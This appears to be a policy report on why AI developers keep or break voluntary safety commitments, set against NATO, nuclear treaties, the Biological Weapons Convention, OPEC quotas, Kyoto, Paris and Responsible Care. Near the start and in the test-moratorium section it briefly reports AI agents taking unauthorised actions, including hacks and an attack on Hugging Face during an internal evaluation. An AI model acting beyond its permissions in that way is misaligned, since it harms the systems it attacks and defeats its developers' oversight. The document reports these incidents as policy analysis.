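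The pauses of summer 2026 suggest that developers restrain themselves more in response to incidents than because of promises. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions, making it the second leading developer to disclose such a pause. OpenAI had paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. But *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) says of the two companies that "neither is stopping".

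The evidence that agreements work would be better if a signatory had held back a model it could profitably sell, named the clause that required it to, and done so while a rival was about to release something similar. Neither decision meets all three conditions.

### What the cases have in common

No company lost its membership in any of these cases. The Seoul list grew, and no company left it. Google and Anthropic kept their places in the Frontier Model Forum, and there is no public sign that the other members withheld warnings or cooperation from them.

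Developers sometimes complied late after publicity, always by publishing a document. Google's model card and xAI's framework both came out after outsiders had complained. The complaints may have sped up publication but were not the only cause, since both companies had already said the documents were coming. The documents were also fairly poor, and some companies without a framework still did not publish one after The Midas Project gave them an F. Anthropic did not restore its pledge to pause after it was criticized. This fits developers' incentives, since a developer gives up almost nothing by publishing a model card but could lose its market position by pausing.

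Lapses tended to recur at the same company. In 2025, xAI had only an unfinished draft by the Seoul deadline, missed its own deadline in May, released Grok 4 without a safety report in July and, according to The Midas Project, exceeded its own limit on dishonesty in August. Google's dispute over Deep Think came less than a year after its dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher writes that this classification should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on its own goals. OpenAI argued that its framework was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear.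 Nobody had the authority to settle the question before the release.

Whether one company's lapse caused another's is much less certain. All these developers faced the same competition, which could have produced similar behaviour even if none of them had been watching the others. In his explanation, Kaplan cited how fast his competitors were moving, not the promises they had broken. The clearest evidence that one lapse caused another would be a developer publicly blaming a rival's lapse for its own decision to weaken a safeguard. OpenAI would provide that evidence if it ever invoked its escape clause, because it would have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

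## How alliances and arms-control groups without expulsion dealt with defectors

The AI developers that missed or dropped commitments in 2025 and 2026 all kept their memberships, as states usually do when they break agreements. Many alliances and arms-control agreements have no expulsion rule, so their members have had to find other ways to deal with a country that stays in but stops cooperating.

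### What treaty law adds when a text is silent

States have one advantage over companies because default rules cover gaps in their agreements. Most of these rules are in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Under Article 56, a state cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, the state must give at least 12 months' notice.

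Article 60 covers breaches, but only "material" ones. A state commits a material breach if it repudiates the treaty without a legal ground, or violates a provision that is essential to the treaty's object or purpose. When a treaty has more than two parties, the others then have three options:

- If they all agree, they can suspend or end the treaty, either with the defaulting state alone or for everyone.
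- A state that the breach especially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state.
- Any other party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. A disarmament treaty is the standard example, because one country's secret rearmament endangers all the others.

The other states can act unanimously against the defaulting state, which has no vote, and this comes close to expulsion. However, under Article 45, a state loses its right to respond to a breach if it knows about the breach and carries on as if nothing had happened.

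The Vienna Convention does not apply to promises by AI developers, because it covers only written agreements between states under international law. Companies made the Seoul commitments, although two governments announced them. A signatory of the Accord can therefore leave without giving 12 months' notice, and the other five can stop complying without first showing that anyone breached it.

Developers could still copy these rules into a future agreement. The rule for disarmament treaties suits them particularly well, since a developer that skips its safety tests puts pressure on every competitor. If only a material breach freed members from the agreement, a safety report published a week late would not free anyone, but the release of an untested frontier model might. A rule like Article 45 would also give members a reason to object promptly, which the Seoul signatories do not seem to have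 done when several of them missed the 2025 deadline.

### NATO left out an expulsion clause on purpose

The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which founded the NATO military alliance, lets a member leave but has no procedure for removing one. According to Just Security's *Can Turkey be Expelled from NATO?*, Canada proposed in December 1948 that the alliance's council should be able to suspend or expel a member, mainly in case communists took over its government. The other negotiators thought such a clause would raise awkward questions about the council's voting, and they dropped the idea.

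Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, gave senators another reason in 1949 for not including a clause to expel members. Such a clause, he said, suggests that "you are rather doubtful about them before you start". He also thought omitting it would hardly matter, because a country that turned communist would leave by itself. AI summit hosts may well share the first concern, but the second argument is much weaker for AI companies, since a company that stops complying can keep the good publicity by staying.

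Lawyers disagree about how easily NATO could remove a member. *Married for Life?* points out that NATO decides by consensus, so the targeted country could in effect veto its own removal. Just Security argues that the other members could instead remove a defaulting country by unanimous decision among themselves, under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention. Turkey, the usual target of such proposals, has not joined the Convention. But an opinion piece in To Vima, which is hostile to Turkey, notes that Article 60 largely reflects customary law, which also binds countries outside the Convention. NATO has never tried this, and its members have preferred to restrict what a distrusted ally can see or buy.

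### Portugal loses access to nuclear plans

In April 1974 Portuguese officers overthrew the country's dictatorship, and the Communist leader Álvaro Cunhal joined the new government. Portugal was then a member of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group (Hansard, February 1974), which discussed how the alliance might use nuclear weapons. The United States feared that its secrets would reach Moscow through Lisbon.

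The Portuguese-language history *Um envolvimento de “baixa intensidade”* reconstructs what happened next from American telegrams. In October Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, pressed West Germany to support postponing the group's November meeting. He then sent a message to Portugal's president, Francisco da Costa Gomes, asking that Portugal temporarily withdraw from the group's activities. Costa Gomes agreed within days. Portugal's withdrawal was formally voluntary, but Kissinger's pressure caused it. A Portuguese minister touring Europe that month told reporters that nobody had removed his country and that the meeting had merely been moved. The group met in Brussels on 10 December, according to NATO's *Final Communiqué*.

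Kissinger combined this penalty with a reward. Three days after the Brussels meeting, the United States announced an aid programme for Portugal that included $20 million in housing loans. American officials also considered much harsher measures. Unredacted's *The US Military Had a Contingency Plan to Take Over Portugal* (2010) describes a Pentagon plan to seize the Azores, the Portuguese islands with an important American air base, if communists took power. In March 1975 Kissinger told President Ford that the United States would probably have to "drive them from NATO", as recorded in the State Department's *Portugal, 1973–1976*. But the Communists won only about an eighth of the vote in April 1975, moderates had prevailed by the end of that year, and Portugal has remained a member. This was mostly due to Portuguese voters and officers, so the case provides little evidence about whether losing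 access changes a member's behaviour.

The arrangement did protect secrets, though, without any expulsion rule. Portugal had not broken the treaty, and the quiet request let its president agree without public humiliation. Members of the Frontier Model Forum could similarly restrict a distrusted company's access to sensitive information.

But the United States owned most of the secrets and could have withheld them if Costa Gomes had refused. No AI developer has that much control over what the Forum's members share, so several rivals would have to withhold information together. They would also have to choose carefully what to withhold. Keeping nuclear plans from Portugal endangered nobody, but a developer that isn't warned about a new attack may leave its users exposed.

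### Turkey loses a fighter jet and keeps its vote

Turkey agreed in 2017 to buy the S-400, a Russian air defence system, for $2.5 billion. It was also a partner in the American-led programme to build the F-35 stealth fighter. The United States worried that an S-400 operating near F-35s would collect information on how to detect them. Goodwin reports in *U.S. Cancels F-35 Sale to Turkey* that the United States warned Turkey for weeks and removed Turkish pilots from F-35 training. The first Russian components arrived anyway on 12 July 2019.

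Five days later the American government announced that it would remove Turkey from the programme. AIN's *Turkey Removed from F-35 Program* (2019) reports that Turkey would not receive the 100 aircraft it had ordered. Turkish companies made more than 900 of the plane's parts, and Israel Hayom's *US boots Turkey off F-35 program over Russian missile deal* (2019) says they stood to lose over $9 billion in work. The removal also caused difficulty for the United States, which had to find other suppliers.

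Whether Turkey had broken a promise was open to dispute. The White House said the purchase undermined commitments NATO members had made to one another to "move away from Russian systems", but the North Atlantic Treaty has no rule on where members buy missiles. The Turkish Foreign Ministry called the country's removal from the F-35 program unilateral and complained that nobody had answered its proposal for a working group with NATO on the issue. The Pentagon in effect rejected the charge of acting alone by saying that the other F-35 partners supported the decision, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Removing NATO Ally Turkey From Stealth Fighter Jet Program* (2019).

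Removing Turkey from the F-35 program protected the aircraft but did not stop Turkey from taking the Russian missiles. Turkey had committed to the purchase two years before the United States acted. A threatened penalty is more likely to prevent a breach if the member hears about it before spending the money. For an AI developer, that means before it trains an expensive model, because by the release date it has already paid for the training and has a strong reason to go ahead.

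Turkey also kept its vote in NATO, which To Vima argues it used to delay Sweden's entry while bargaining to buy American F-16s. But Turkey remained a useful ally. The Istanbul Policy Center (2026) notes that although Turkey has refused to join Western sanctions on Russia, it has sent Ukraine military aid and restricted the passage of warships into the Black Sea since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. NATO would have lost that help if it had expelled Turkey. In July 2026, Turkey hosted the alliance's summit in Ankara.

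AI developers have no joint product like the F-35 that one member controls and the others badly want. The nearest equivalents are chips and cloud computing, which a few developers and their suppliers sell to others. An agreement could at least avoid NATO's voting problem by barring a member from voting on matters connected to its own alleged breach.

### The 2% pledge: eight slow years, then three fast ones

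NATO's spending pledge resembles a voluntary AI commitment more closely than its treaty does. At a summit in Wales in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, members that spent less than 2% of GDP on defence said they would "aim to move towards" that level within a decade. Defence ministers had already agreed on the same figure in 2006. The pledge had no penalty, but NATO published each member's spending every year. NATO says it uses a common definition that excludes items such as civil defence.

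The table gives the number of members at or above 2%, as NATO first reported it for each year. Later revisions changed some of these figures slightly.

| Year | Members at 2% or more | Total members |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | 28 |
| 2015 | 5 | 28 |
| 2016 | 5 | 28 |
| 2017 | 4 | 29 |
| 2018 | 7 | 29 |
| 2019 | 9 | 29 |
| 2020 | 11 | 30 |
| 2021 | 8 | 30 |
| 2022 | 7 | 30 |
| 2023 | 11 | 31 |
| 2024 | 22 | 32 |
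| 2025 | All except Iceland, which has no armed forces | 32 |

Over eight years of annual reports, the number of members meeting the spending target rose from three to seven. The 2020 peak is partly due to the pandemic, which shrank economies and so made the same military budget a larger share of GDP. President Trump had also been demanding higher spending since 2017, so peer reporting was not the only cause of this modest rise.

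The number of NATO members meeting the 2% spending pledge rose from seven to 22 in the two years after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, although two of the additional countries, Finland and Sweden, were new members. Aris (2026), in *All Nato members reach 2% GDP defence spending for the first time*, writes that nearly everybody ignored the pledge until Trump changed that. The timing does not support this for 2023 and 2024, when Joe Biden was president, though Trump's campaign speeches in early 2024 may have added to members' worry.

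American pressure better explains why the last nine countries reached 2% in 2025, after Trump had returned to office. Several of them are far from Russia and did only what the pledge required. Spain, Portugal, Canada, Belgium and Albania spent exactly 2%, according to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025* (2026). Poland, which borders Russia and Ukraine, was spending an estimated 4.48% (Euronews, 2025). A government responding only to the Russian threat would be unlikely to spend exactly the target amount. The published target therefore did matter, mostly because it gave the United States a specific figure to demand.

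Counting only the members that have reached the target also leaves out progress by those still below it. NATO's annual report for 2025 estimates that the European members and Canada increased their defence spending by 106% in real terms between 2014 and 2025, including 20% in 2025 alone. That implies growth of about 72% over the first ten years, when many of these countries were still missing the target. A tracker that records AI commitments only as "kept" or "not kept" would leave out partial progress in the same way.

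The dispute continued after members met the target. In June 2025 NATO members promised to spend 5% of GDP by 2035, with 3.5% for core defence and the rest for broader security. According to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?*, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, criticised some members a year later for lacking a credible path to the new target and announced a six-month review of American forces. The Estonian research institute ICDS (2026) thinks members are generally on track but still face financial and political obstacles.

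AI developers could copy NATO's common definition and annual table, for example by all reporting the share of computing power they use for safety research. The pressures that made NATO's laggards spend more are harder to copy. Russia's invasion made the danger obvious, and the United States could threaten to stop protecting its allies. A serious AI incident might also make the danger obvious, as the training pauses of summer 2026 suggest, but no developer provides protection that its rivals would be afraid to lose.

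### Exceptions in the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an even closer match in legal form to a voluntary agreement among AI developers, because its guidelines are not legally binding, it decides by consensus, and it has no sanctions for members that break the guidelines. Governments that export nuclear technology formed the group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using material from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

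In 1992 the members agreed not to sell reactors or reactor fuel to a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers unless all of that country's nuclear facilities were under international inspection. Neither India nor Pakistan met this condition. But members could still honour contracts they had signed before the rule applied to them, and they could supply items essential to the safe operation of an existing plant that was itself under inspection.

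Russia relied on the safety exception when it agreed in 2000 to supply uranium fuel to India's Tarapur power station. According to the American account, 32 of the 34 governments at a special meeting that December objected. They doubted that running out of fuel alone made a plant unsafe. Russia delivered the fuel in early 2001 and stayed in the group.

The objections had some effect. In 2004 Russia declined to supply more fuel, citing the group's rules. It resumed supplies in 2006, while the United States, which had led the objections to Russia's sale, was seeking an exemption for India. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to grant the exemption.

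China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. It had already built one reactor for Pakistan at Chashma and agreed to build a second, and the other members accepted that both fell under the exception for earlier contracts. China later agreed to build a third and a fourth, arguing that its earlier cooperation agreement with Pakistan covered them. American officials replied that anything beyond the projects listed in 2004 needed the group's approval. China never obtained that approval, and both reactors were running by 2017. China also built two larger reactors near Karachi, and work on a fifth reactor at Chashma began in December 2024.

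China is still a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and because the group decides by consensus, China has been able to block India's application to join. The other governments had no agreed penalty, and several wanted China's help with other problems, such as Iran and North Korea.

In both cases the exception caused most of the damage, because the member that wanted to use it also decided what it meant. OpenAI likewise interpreted its own framework when it argued that the framework did not require extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. An AI agreement could require each company to list its existing contracts and models when it joins, and apply the new rules to anything not listed. It could also require the other members' approval before any company uses a safety exception.

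A reactor takes years to build and is visible from space, so China's critics could object at several annual meetings. An AI developer can release a model in an afternoon, so a procedure that depends on the next scheduled meeting would be far too slow.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The most relevant precedent for a mutual pause in AI development is probably the moratorium on nuclear tests that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed. It rested on separate public statements, with no treaty or inspectors. The Americans and British stopped testing at the end of October 1958, when negotiations on a permanent ban began in Geneva.

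The moratorium nearly failed immediately. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November. President Eisenhower said this freed the United States from its promise, but that it would hold off testing for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped too, and none of the three tested another weapon for almost three years. If Eisenhower had responded to the first violation by resuming tests, there might have been no moratorium.

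The arrangement weakened over time. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet Union complained that its rivals' ally was making progress while it refrained from testing. Nobody had defined exactly what counted as a test, and American scientists carried out several dozen tiny experiments that released almost no nuclear energy, which they did not regard as weapons tests.

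On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. More than 50 tests followed in about two months, including the largest explosion ever set off by humans. The Soviet Union had clearly been preparing while its promise not to test was still in force. The United States conducted a small underground test within two weeks but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962.

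Fudenberg and Koh describe the same advantage from hidden preparation in their model of AI developers. A developer could observe a pause on training while it assembled the data, chips and code for an enormous training run, then start the run on the day it withdrew. A pause agreement should therefore cover preparations or require long notice of withdrawal. Ninety days' notice would be much more useful than two days', as long as someone could check that the developer was not already training.

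The search for a ban continued after the collapse. The public remained alarmed about radioactive fallout, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both sides. Negotiators had been stuck on how many inspections a complete ban would need, since small underground explosions were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. In the summer of 1963 they gave up on banning underground tests and agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow that August. Its exit clause requires three months' notice, and it has no expulsion clause.

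The negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which they could not reliably verify. This was a considerable limitation, because both superpowers continued testing underground for decades. An AI agreement could likewise start with public releases and leave secret internal models for later. But a training run leaves no trace comparable to fallout drifting across borders, and a dangerous model can do harm before its developer releases it. An agreement limited to what outsiders can easily see would miss cases like the attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents in an internal evaluation.

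### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how badly a promise can fail when nobody checks that it is kept. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach can consult the others or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

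The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention, yet it greatly expanded its own weapons programme at about the time it joined. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes founded in the early 1970s. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too, though the United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969. Because the treaty had no way to verify compliance, it gave them no evidence that would have changed their minds.

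In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised the matter the following year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Nobody could settle the question because outside investigators had no right to visit the site.

The decisive evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. The American and British governments then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and their experts visited several Soviet sites in 1991. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the programme's existence in 1992. By then it had violated the Biological Weapons Convention for most of two decades, and the Soviet Union had remained a member throughout.

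The other members did not abandon the treaty in response. The United States did not restart its biological weapons programme, probably because it saw little military use for one when it already had nuclear weapons. AI developers cannot count on such restraint, since a secret breach could give one of them a product that its competitors also want to sell.

A more direct parallel is the difficulty of telling permitted from forbidden work. The same fermentation tank can produce a vaccine or a weapon, much as the same data centre can run safety tests or train a model that a company promised not to build, so somebody has to see what is happening inside. AI companies are easier to observe in one respect, because their employees can resign and talk to a journalist without fleeing the country.

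Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later tried to add inspections. They negotiated from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would expose trade secrets and defence research without reliably catching cheats. Trade secrets were reportedly also an obstacle in the talks about embedded evaluators, but Anthropic's terms for METR are the kind of compromise that the treaty's members have still not reached.

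## What oil, climate and industry agreements show about compliance without penalties

Oil producers, chemical companies, nuclear operators and governments negotiating over the climate have all made expensive promises to one another. Their agreements are easier to judge than most military ones because there are records of the barrels, emissions or accidents. These records are also evidence in a long-running dispute over whether an agreement needs penalties at all.

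### Do members break promises because they can't keep them or because they won't?

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) makes the best-known case against relying on penalties. It argues that states usually break treaties because the text is unclear, the government lacks the money or expertise to do what it promised, or the change takes longer than planned, and seldom because they have calculated that cheating benefits them. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, had to report how much of certain chemicals they used. Four years after the signing, only about half had fully done so. Most of the others were developing countries that did not know how to collect the figures, a problem that fines would not have solved.

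Chayes and Chayes also think that penalties are too costly and too hard to organise to be the main tool. They would rather keep breaches at a tolerable level, much as the police ignore drivers slightly over the speed limit. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States complained for years, Soviet officials eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar, and the treaty stayed in force throughout. But the United States had also linked the dispute to progress on future arms agreements, which was a penalty of sorts.

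Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that high compliance may only mean that states make easy promises. They imagine a school board member who cuts her orchestras' rehearsals by 75%, hears few wrong notes at the next concerts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, although the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

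Downs and colleagues therefore measure an agreement by its depth, meaning how much it requires members to change what they would have done without it. Suppose ten AI developers each test their models for two months. If all ten promise two months of testing, compliance is 100% and nothing changes. If they promise six months, but only six comply and the other four keep testing for two, compliance is 60% and the average test rises to 4.4 months. Anthropic had published its safety policy eight months before the Seoul summit, so its compliance with the commitment to publish one is not evidence that the Seoul commitments changed anything.

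Deeper promises also need stronger penalties, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit or more. New rules then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. A port could turn away or detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Almost every owner complied, although the tanks were expensive and left less room for cargo. The new rules introduced the threat of detention, but they also made inspection easier, since an inspector can check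 a tank in port much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. The example therefore cannot show which change mattered more.

The two sides agree on more than this summary may suggest. Chayes and Chayes mention that whaling nations fully complied with their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed anyway. Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

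The two explanations can still be tested against each other. A case supports Chayes and Chayes if breaches occur mostly where rules are vague or members lack the means to comply, and become less common when members get help. It supports Downs and colleagues if members with clear rules and ample means stop complying once compliance becomes expensive.

### OPEC: a clear number that members usually exceed

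The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has set production quotas for its members since 1982 to keep oil off the market and raise the price. Each quota is a number of barrels a day, and outsiders can estimate a country's output without relying on its government, so OPEC has few of the problems that vague wording causes in AI agreements.

*The Emperor Has No Clothes* (Colgan 2014) compared OPEC's quotas with its monthly output from 1982 to 2009 and found that the group as a whole exceeded its quotas 96% of the time. Iran had the best record but still exceeded its quota in 72% of months, and Algeria exceeded its quota every month. On average, the nine main members produced 10% more than they had agreed, though Colgan notes that another economist's estimate for a different period is only 4%.

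Colgan then asked whether the quotas had any effect at all, since members might cheat a little and still produce less than they otherwise would. He found little sign of it:

- Changes in quotas explained less than 2% of the monthly changes in the group's output.
- Countries' output grew about as fast after they joined OPEC as before.
- Members used up their reserves more slowly than other producers, but the difference largely disappeared once he took account of factors such as the size of their reserves and the risk to investors.

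These tests cannot prove that the quotas had no effect. Members other than Saudi Arabia produced 6.6% less than Colgan's model predicted, which might be chance or a small amount of real restraint. Other economists have concluded that OPEC does influence output, and Levi writes in *Is OPEC a Paper Tiger?* that there is remarkably little agreement on the question.

The record is evidence against the theory that members break oil production limits because they are unable to comply. The rule was clear, and a government usually finds it easier to pump less oil than more. Ibrahim found that spare capacity was the main driver of cheating from 2000 to 2012, so members cheated more when they were able to produce more. Kazakhstan has a stronger case than most that compliance is difficult, because foreign companies run its largest oilfields and its government says it cannot easily order them to cut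 output. But the government also approved the expansion of those fields.

Colgan concludes that OPEC sets easy goals and fails to meet even those. OPEC therefore does not perfectly fit the opposing theory either, which holds that states choose promises they would have kept anyway. Members are probably tempted to exceed even a generous quota because one more barrel is profitable on almost any day.

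#### Saudi Arabia retaliates

In the early 1980s Saudi Arabia made up for much of the other OPEC members' overproduction by cutting its own output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to little more than 2 million in mid-1985. It then roughly doubled its output within months. The price of oil fell from around $30 a barrel to around $10 by the middle of 1986, and that December the members agreed on new quotas.

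Accounts of cartels often present this as punishment for cheating, while Colgan says Saudi Arabia wanted market share. Both are plausible, because Saudi Arabia had lost sales to cheating members and also to producers such as Britain and Norway, which had no quotas to break. If it was a punishment, it got the other members to negotiate again but did not make them comply for long. Colgan's figures show overproduction in nearly every month of the following two decades.

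Retaliation of this kind is also badly aimed. The low price hurt members that had cheated very little, along with Saudi Arabia itself.

#### Paying back the excess

OPEC+, which includes OPEC members and other countries such as Russia, Kazakhstan and Oman, has tried a gentler remedy than a price war. A country that has produced too much since January 2024 promises to make up for it by producing less than its target later, on a published monthly schedule. In early 2026, Iraq, Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Oman had such plans.

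The compensation schedules kept changing. The table compares three versions, reported in Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans from 4 Countries* (2026), TASS's *OPEC+ countries to compensate 3.944 mln bpd of overproduced oil by July* (2026) and Fakti.bg's *OPEC+ countries will compensate for 3.797 million barrels per day* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Cut promised in the January plan (barrels a day) | In the plan of 4 March | In the next plan |
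|---|---|---|---|
| February | 708,000 | 727,000 | |
| March | 710,000 | 756,000 | 1,214,000 |
| April | 810,000 | 793,000 | 789,000 |
| May | 831,000 | 818,000 | 895,000 |
| June | 829,000 | 850,000 | 899,000 |

The cut due in March rose by 70% between the January plan and the last version, probably because the overproducers had fallen further behind. Some of the promises were also hard to believe. Under the January plan, for example, Kazakhstan would have produced 569,000 barrels a day less than its March target of 1.569 million, a cut of 36%.

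Anyone tracking such plans should check the units. TASS's headline figure of 3.944 million barrels a day is the sum of five monthly rates, and the average cut was about 790,000 barrels a day. Shafaq News' *OPEC* (2026) also adds up Iraq's monthly rates.

It may never be clear whether the compensation plans would have worked. Anil reports in *OPEC secretariat receives updated compensation plans* that war between Iran, the United States and Israel was disrupting oil flows from the Gulf by early March. A fall in output after that is therefore poor evidence of compliance.

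AI developers could also agree to make up for breaches later. A company that released a model a month early could be required to test its next one for an extra month. The OPEC+ schedules suggest that someone other than that company would have to approve any change to the dates for the extra testing.

#### The UAE leaves

On 28 April 2026 the UAE, then OPEC's third-largest producer with about 14% of the group's capacity, announced that it would leave OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May. Its energy minister said having no obligations to the group would give the country flexibility, according to CNA's *UAE leaves OPEC and OPEC+ in huge blow*. Drilling Contractor's *UAE announces withdrawal from OPEC* (2026) quotes an analyst who traces the decision to a dispute over the UAE's capacity and quota, and to growing tension with Saudi Arabia.

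The exit also released the UAE from the last two months of its compensation plan. That was probably not why it left, because it owed only about 55,000 barrels a day in those months under the January plan, less than 2% of its target.

The UAE's departure is a small piece of evidence that quotas can matter. The UAE had exceeded its quota in 96% of months in Colgan's data, and a country that can ignore its quota has little reason to leave over it. But by 2026 the UAE owed very little compensation and was complaining that it could not use its capacity, which suggests the recent limits had held it back. Chayes and Chayes would probably say that the bargain no longer matched the UAE's interests.

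Qatar, Ecuador and Angola had already left OPEC since 2019. Without the UAE, OPEC's share of world crude output could fall from 35% to 31%, according to American government figures in *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (Times of Oman, 2026). But the other seven countries that had coordinated voluntary cuts with the UAE carried on, and agreed to hold their output steady for December (Lee, *OPEC+ Countries Maintain Production Levels*, 2026).

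### Kyoto had a penalty and Paris has none

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of richer countries from 2008 to 2012. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up 1.3 times the excess in the next period and lost the right to sell emission permits to other countries.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17% above that level. In December 2011 it gave the year's notice that the treaty required for withdrawal, which carried no penalty. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the commitment period ended. Peter Kent, the environment minister, said that meeting the target would have cost about C$14 billion.

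The penalty would have been weak even if Canada had stayed, because it applied to a country's target for the next period and no country had to accept one. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but declined new targets. Barrett's model of self-enforcing treaties, in which countries can always choose to stay out, is useful for understanding this problem.

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that all 36 countries that took part throughout had complied, although nine of them emitted more than their limits and had to use permits or credits from elsewhere. Together, the 36 countries' emissions were 2.4 billion tonnes a year below their targets. The paper attributes about 2.2 billion tonnes of that to generous targets for former communist countries, whose industries had collapsed in the 1990s. This makes Kyoto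 a strong example of the pattern Downs and colleagues describe, in which compliance is high because the commitments are easy to meet.

The 100% figure also leaves out Canada, which withdrew and so could no longer be in breach. Anyone tracking the Accord should therefore keep former signatories in the count. If one of six companies breaks its promise and leaves, compliance has fallen to 83%, even though all five remaining members are complying.

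One of Kyoto's penalties did seem to work. In April 2008 its compliance committee found that Greece's system for measuring emissions did not meet the rules, and suspended Greece's right to trade permits. Greece fixed the system and regained the right that November. This was an administrative failure of the kind Chayes and Chayes describe, and Greece probably fixed it faster because it had lost the right to trade. The repair was also cheap, unlike the cuts that Canada had avoided.

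Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own climate plan and must submit a new one every five years, but it has no legal duty to reach the target in the plan. Article 15 creates a committee of experts that must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The committee can ask a country why it has not submitted a plan, help it find money or advice, and publish a finding that the plan is missing. It cannot penalise a country for failing to reach its own target.

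Frontier safety policies are structured much like the Paris Agreement, with each developer choosing its own thresholds. Developers' early record on deadlines is also similar. New climate plans were due by 10 February 2025, the day the Paris AI summit opened, and only about a dozen of the agreement's 195 members submitted one in time. By the end of September, 64 had submitted one. The long delay followed by partial compliance is consistent with Chayes and Chayes's point about time, but several rich countries with plenty of expertise were also late.

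The Paris Agreement has no penalties, yet the United States left it in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. It is also unclear how much the agreement has changed emissions. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, down from the 3 to 3.5°C forecast when governments adopted the agreement. But solar panels and batteries became much cheaper over the same decade, and countries would have bought many of them without any treaty.

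### Responsible Care: members polluted more and had fewer accidents

In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's main trade association responded in 1988 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to accept its principles and work towards six codes of practice, on matters such as preventing pollution and responding to emergencies. Members graded their own progress. The association could in theory expel a company that ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

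King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked by comparing members with similar companies outside the association. They used a federal register in which American factories report their releases of toxic chemicals, and weighted each chemical by how harmful it is. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size and type, and tracked how far each plant was above or below that level between 1987 and 1996.

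Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that companies could join for the good reputation and then do little, because nobody punished them. Lenox and Nash (2003) also found that companies with more pollution were more likely to join, as one would expect if membership provided cover. A forestry programme whose trade association did expel members seems to have attracted cleaner companies.

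Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, repeated the test with 3,278 plants and data up to 2001. They tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Such corrections are never perfect, and the exact figure matters less than the fact that two separate analyses found no benefit.

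A companion study by the same two researchers, also from 2013, found nearly the opposite for accidents. It estimated that membership reduced them by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69%. The programme's members, codes and lack of sanctions were the same in both cases.

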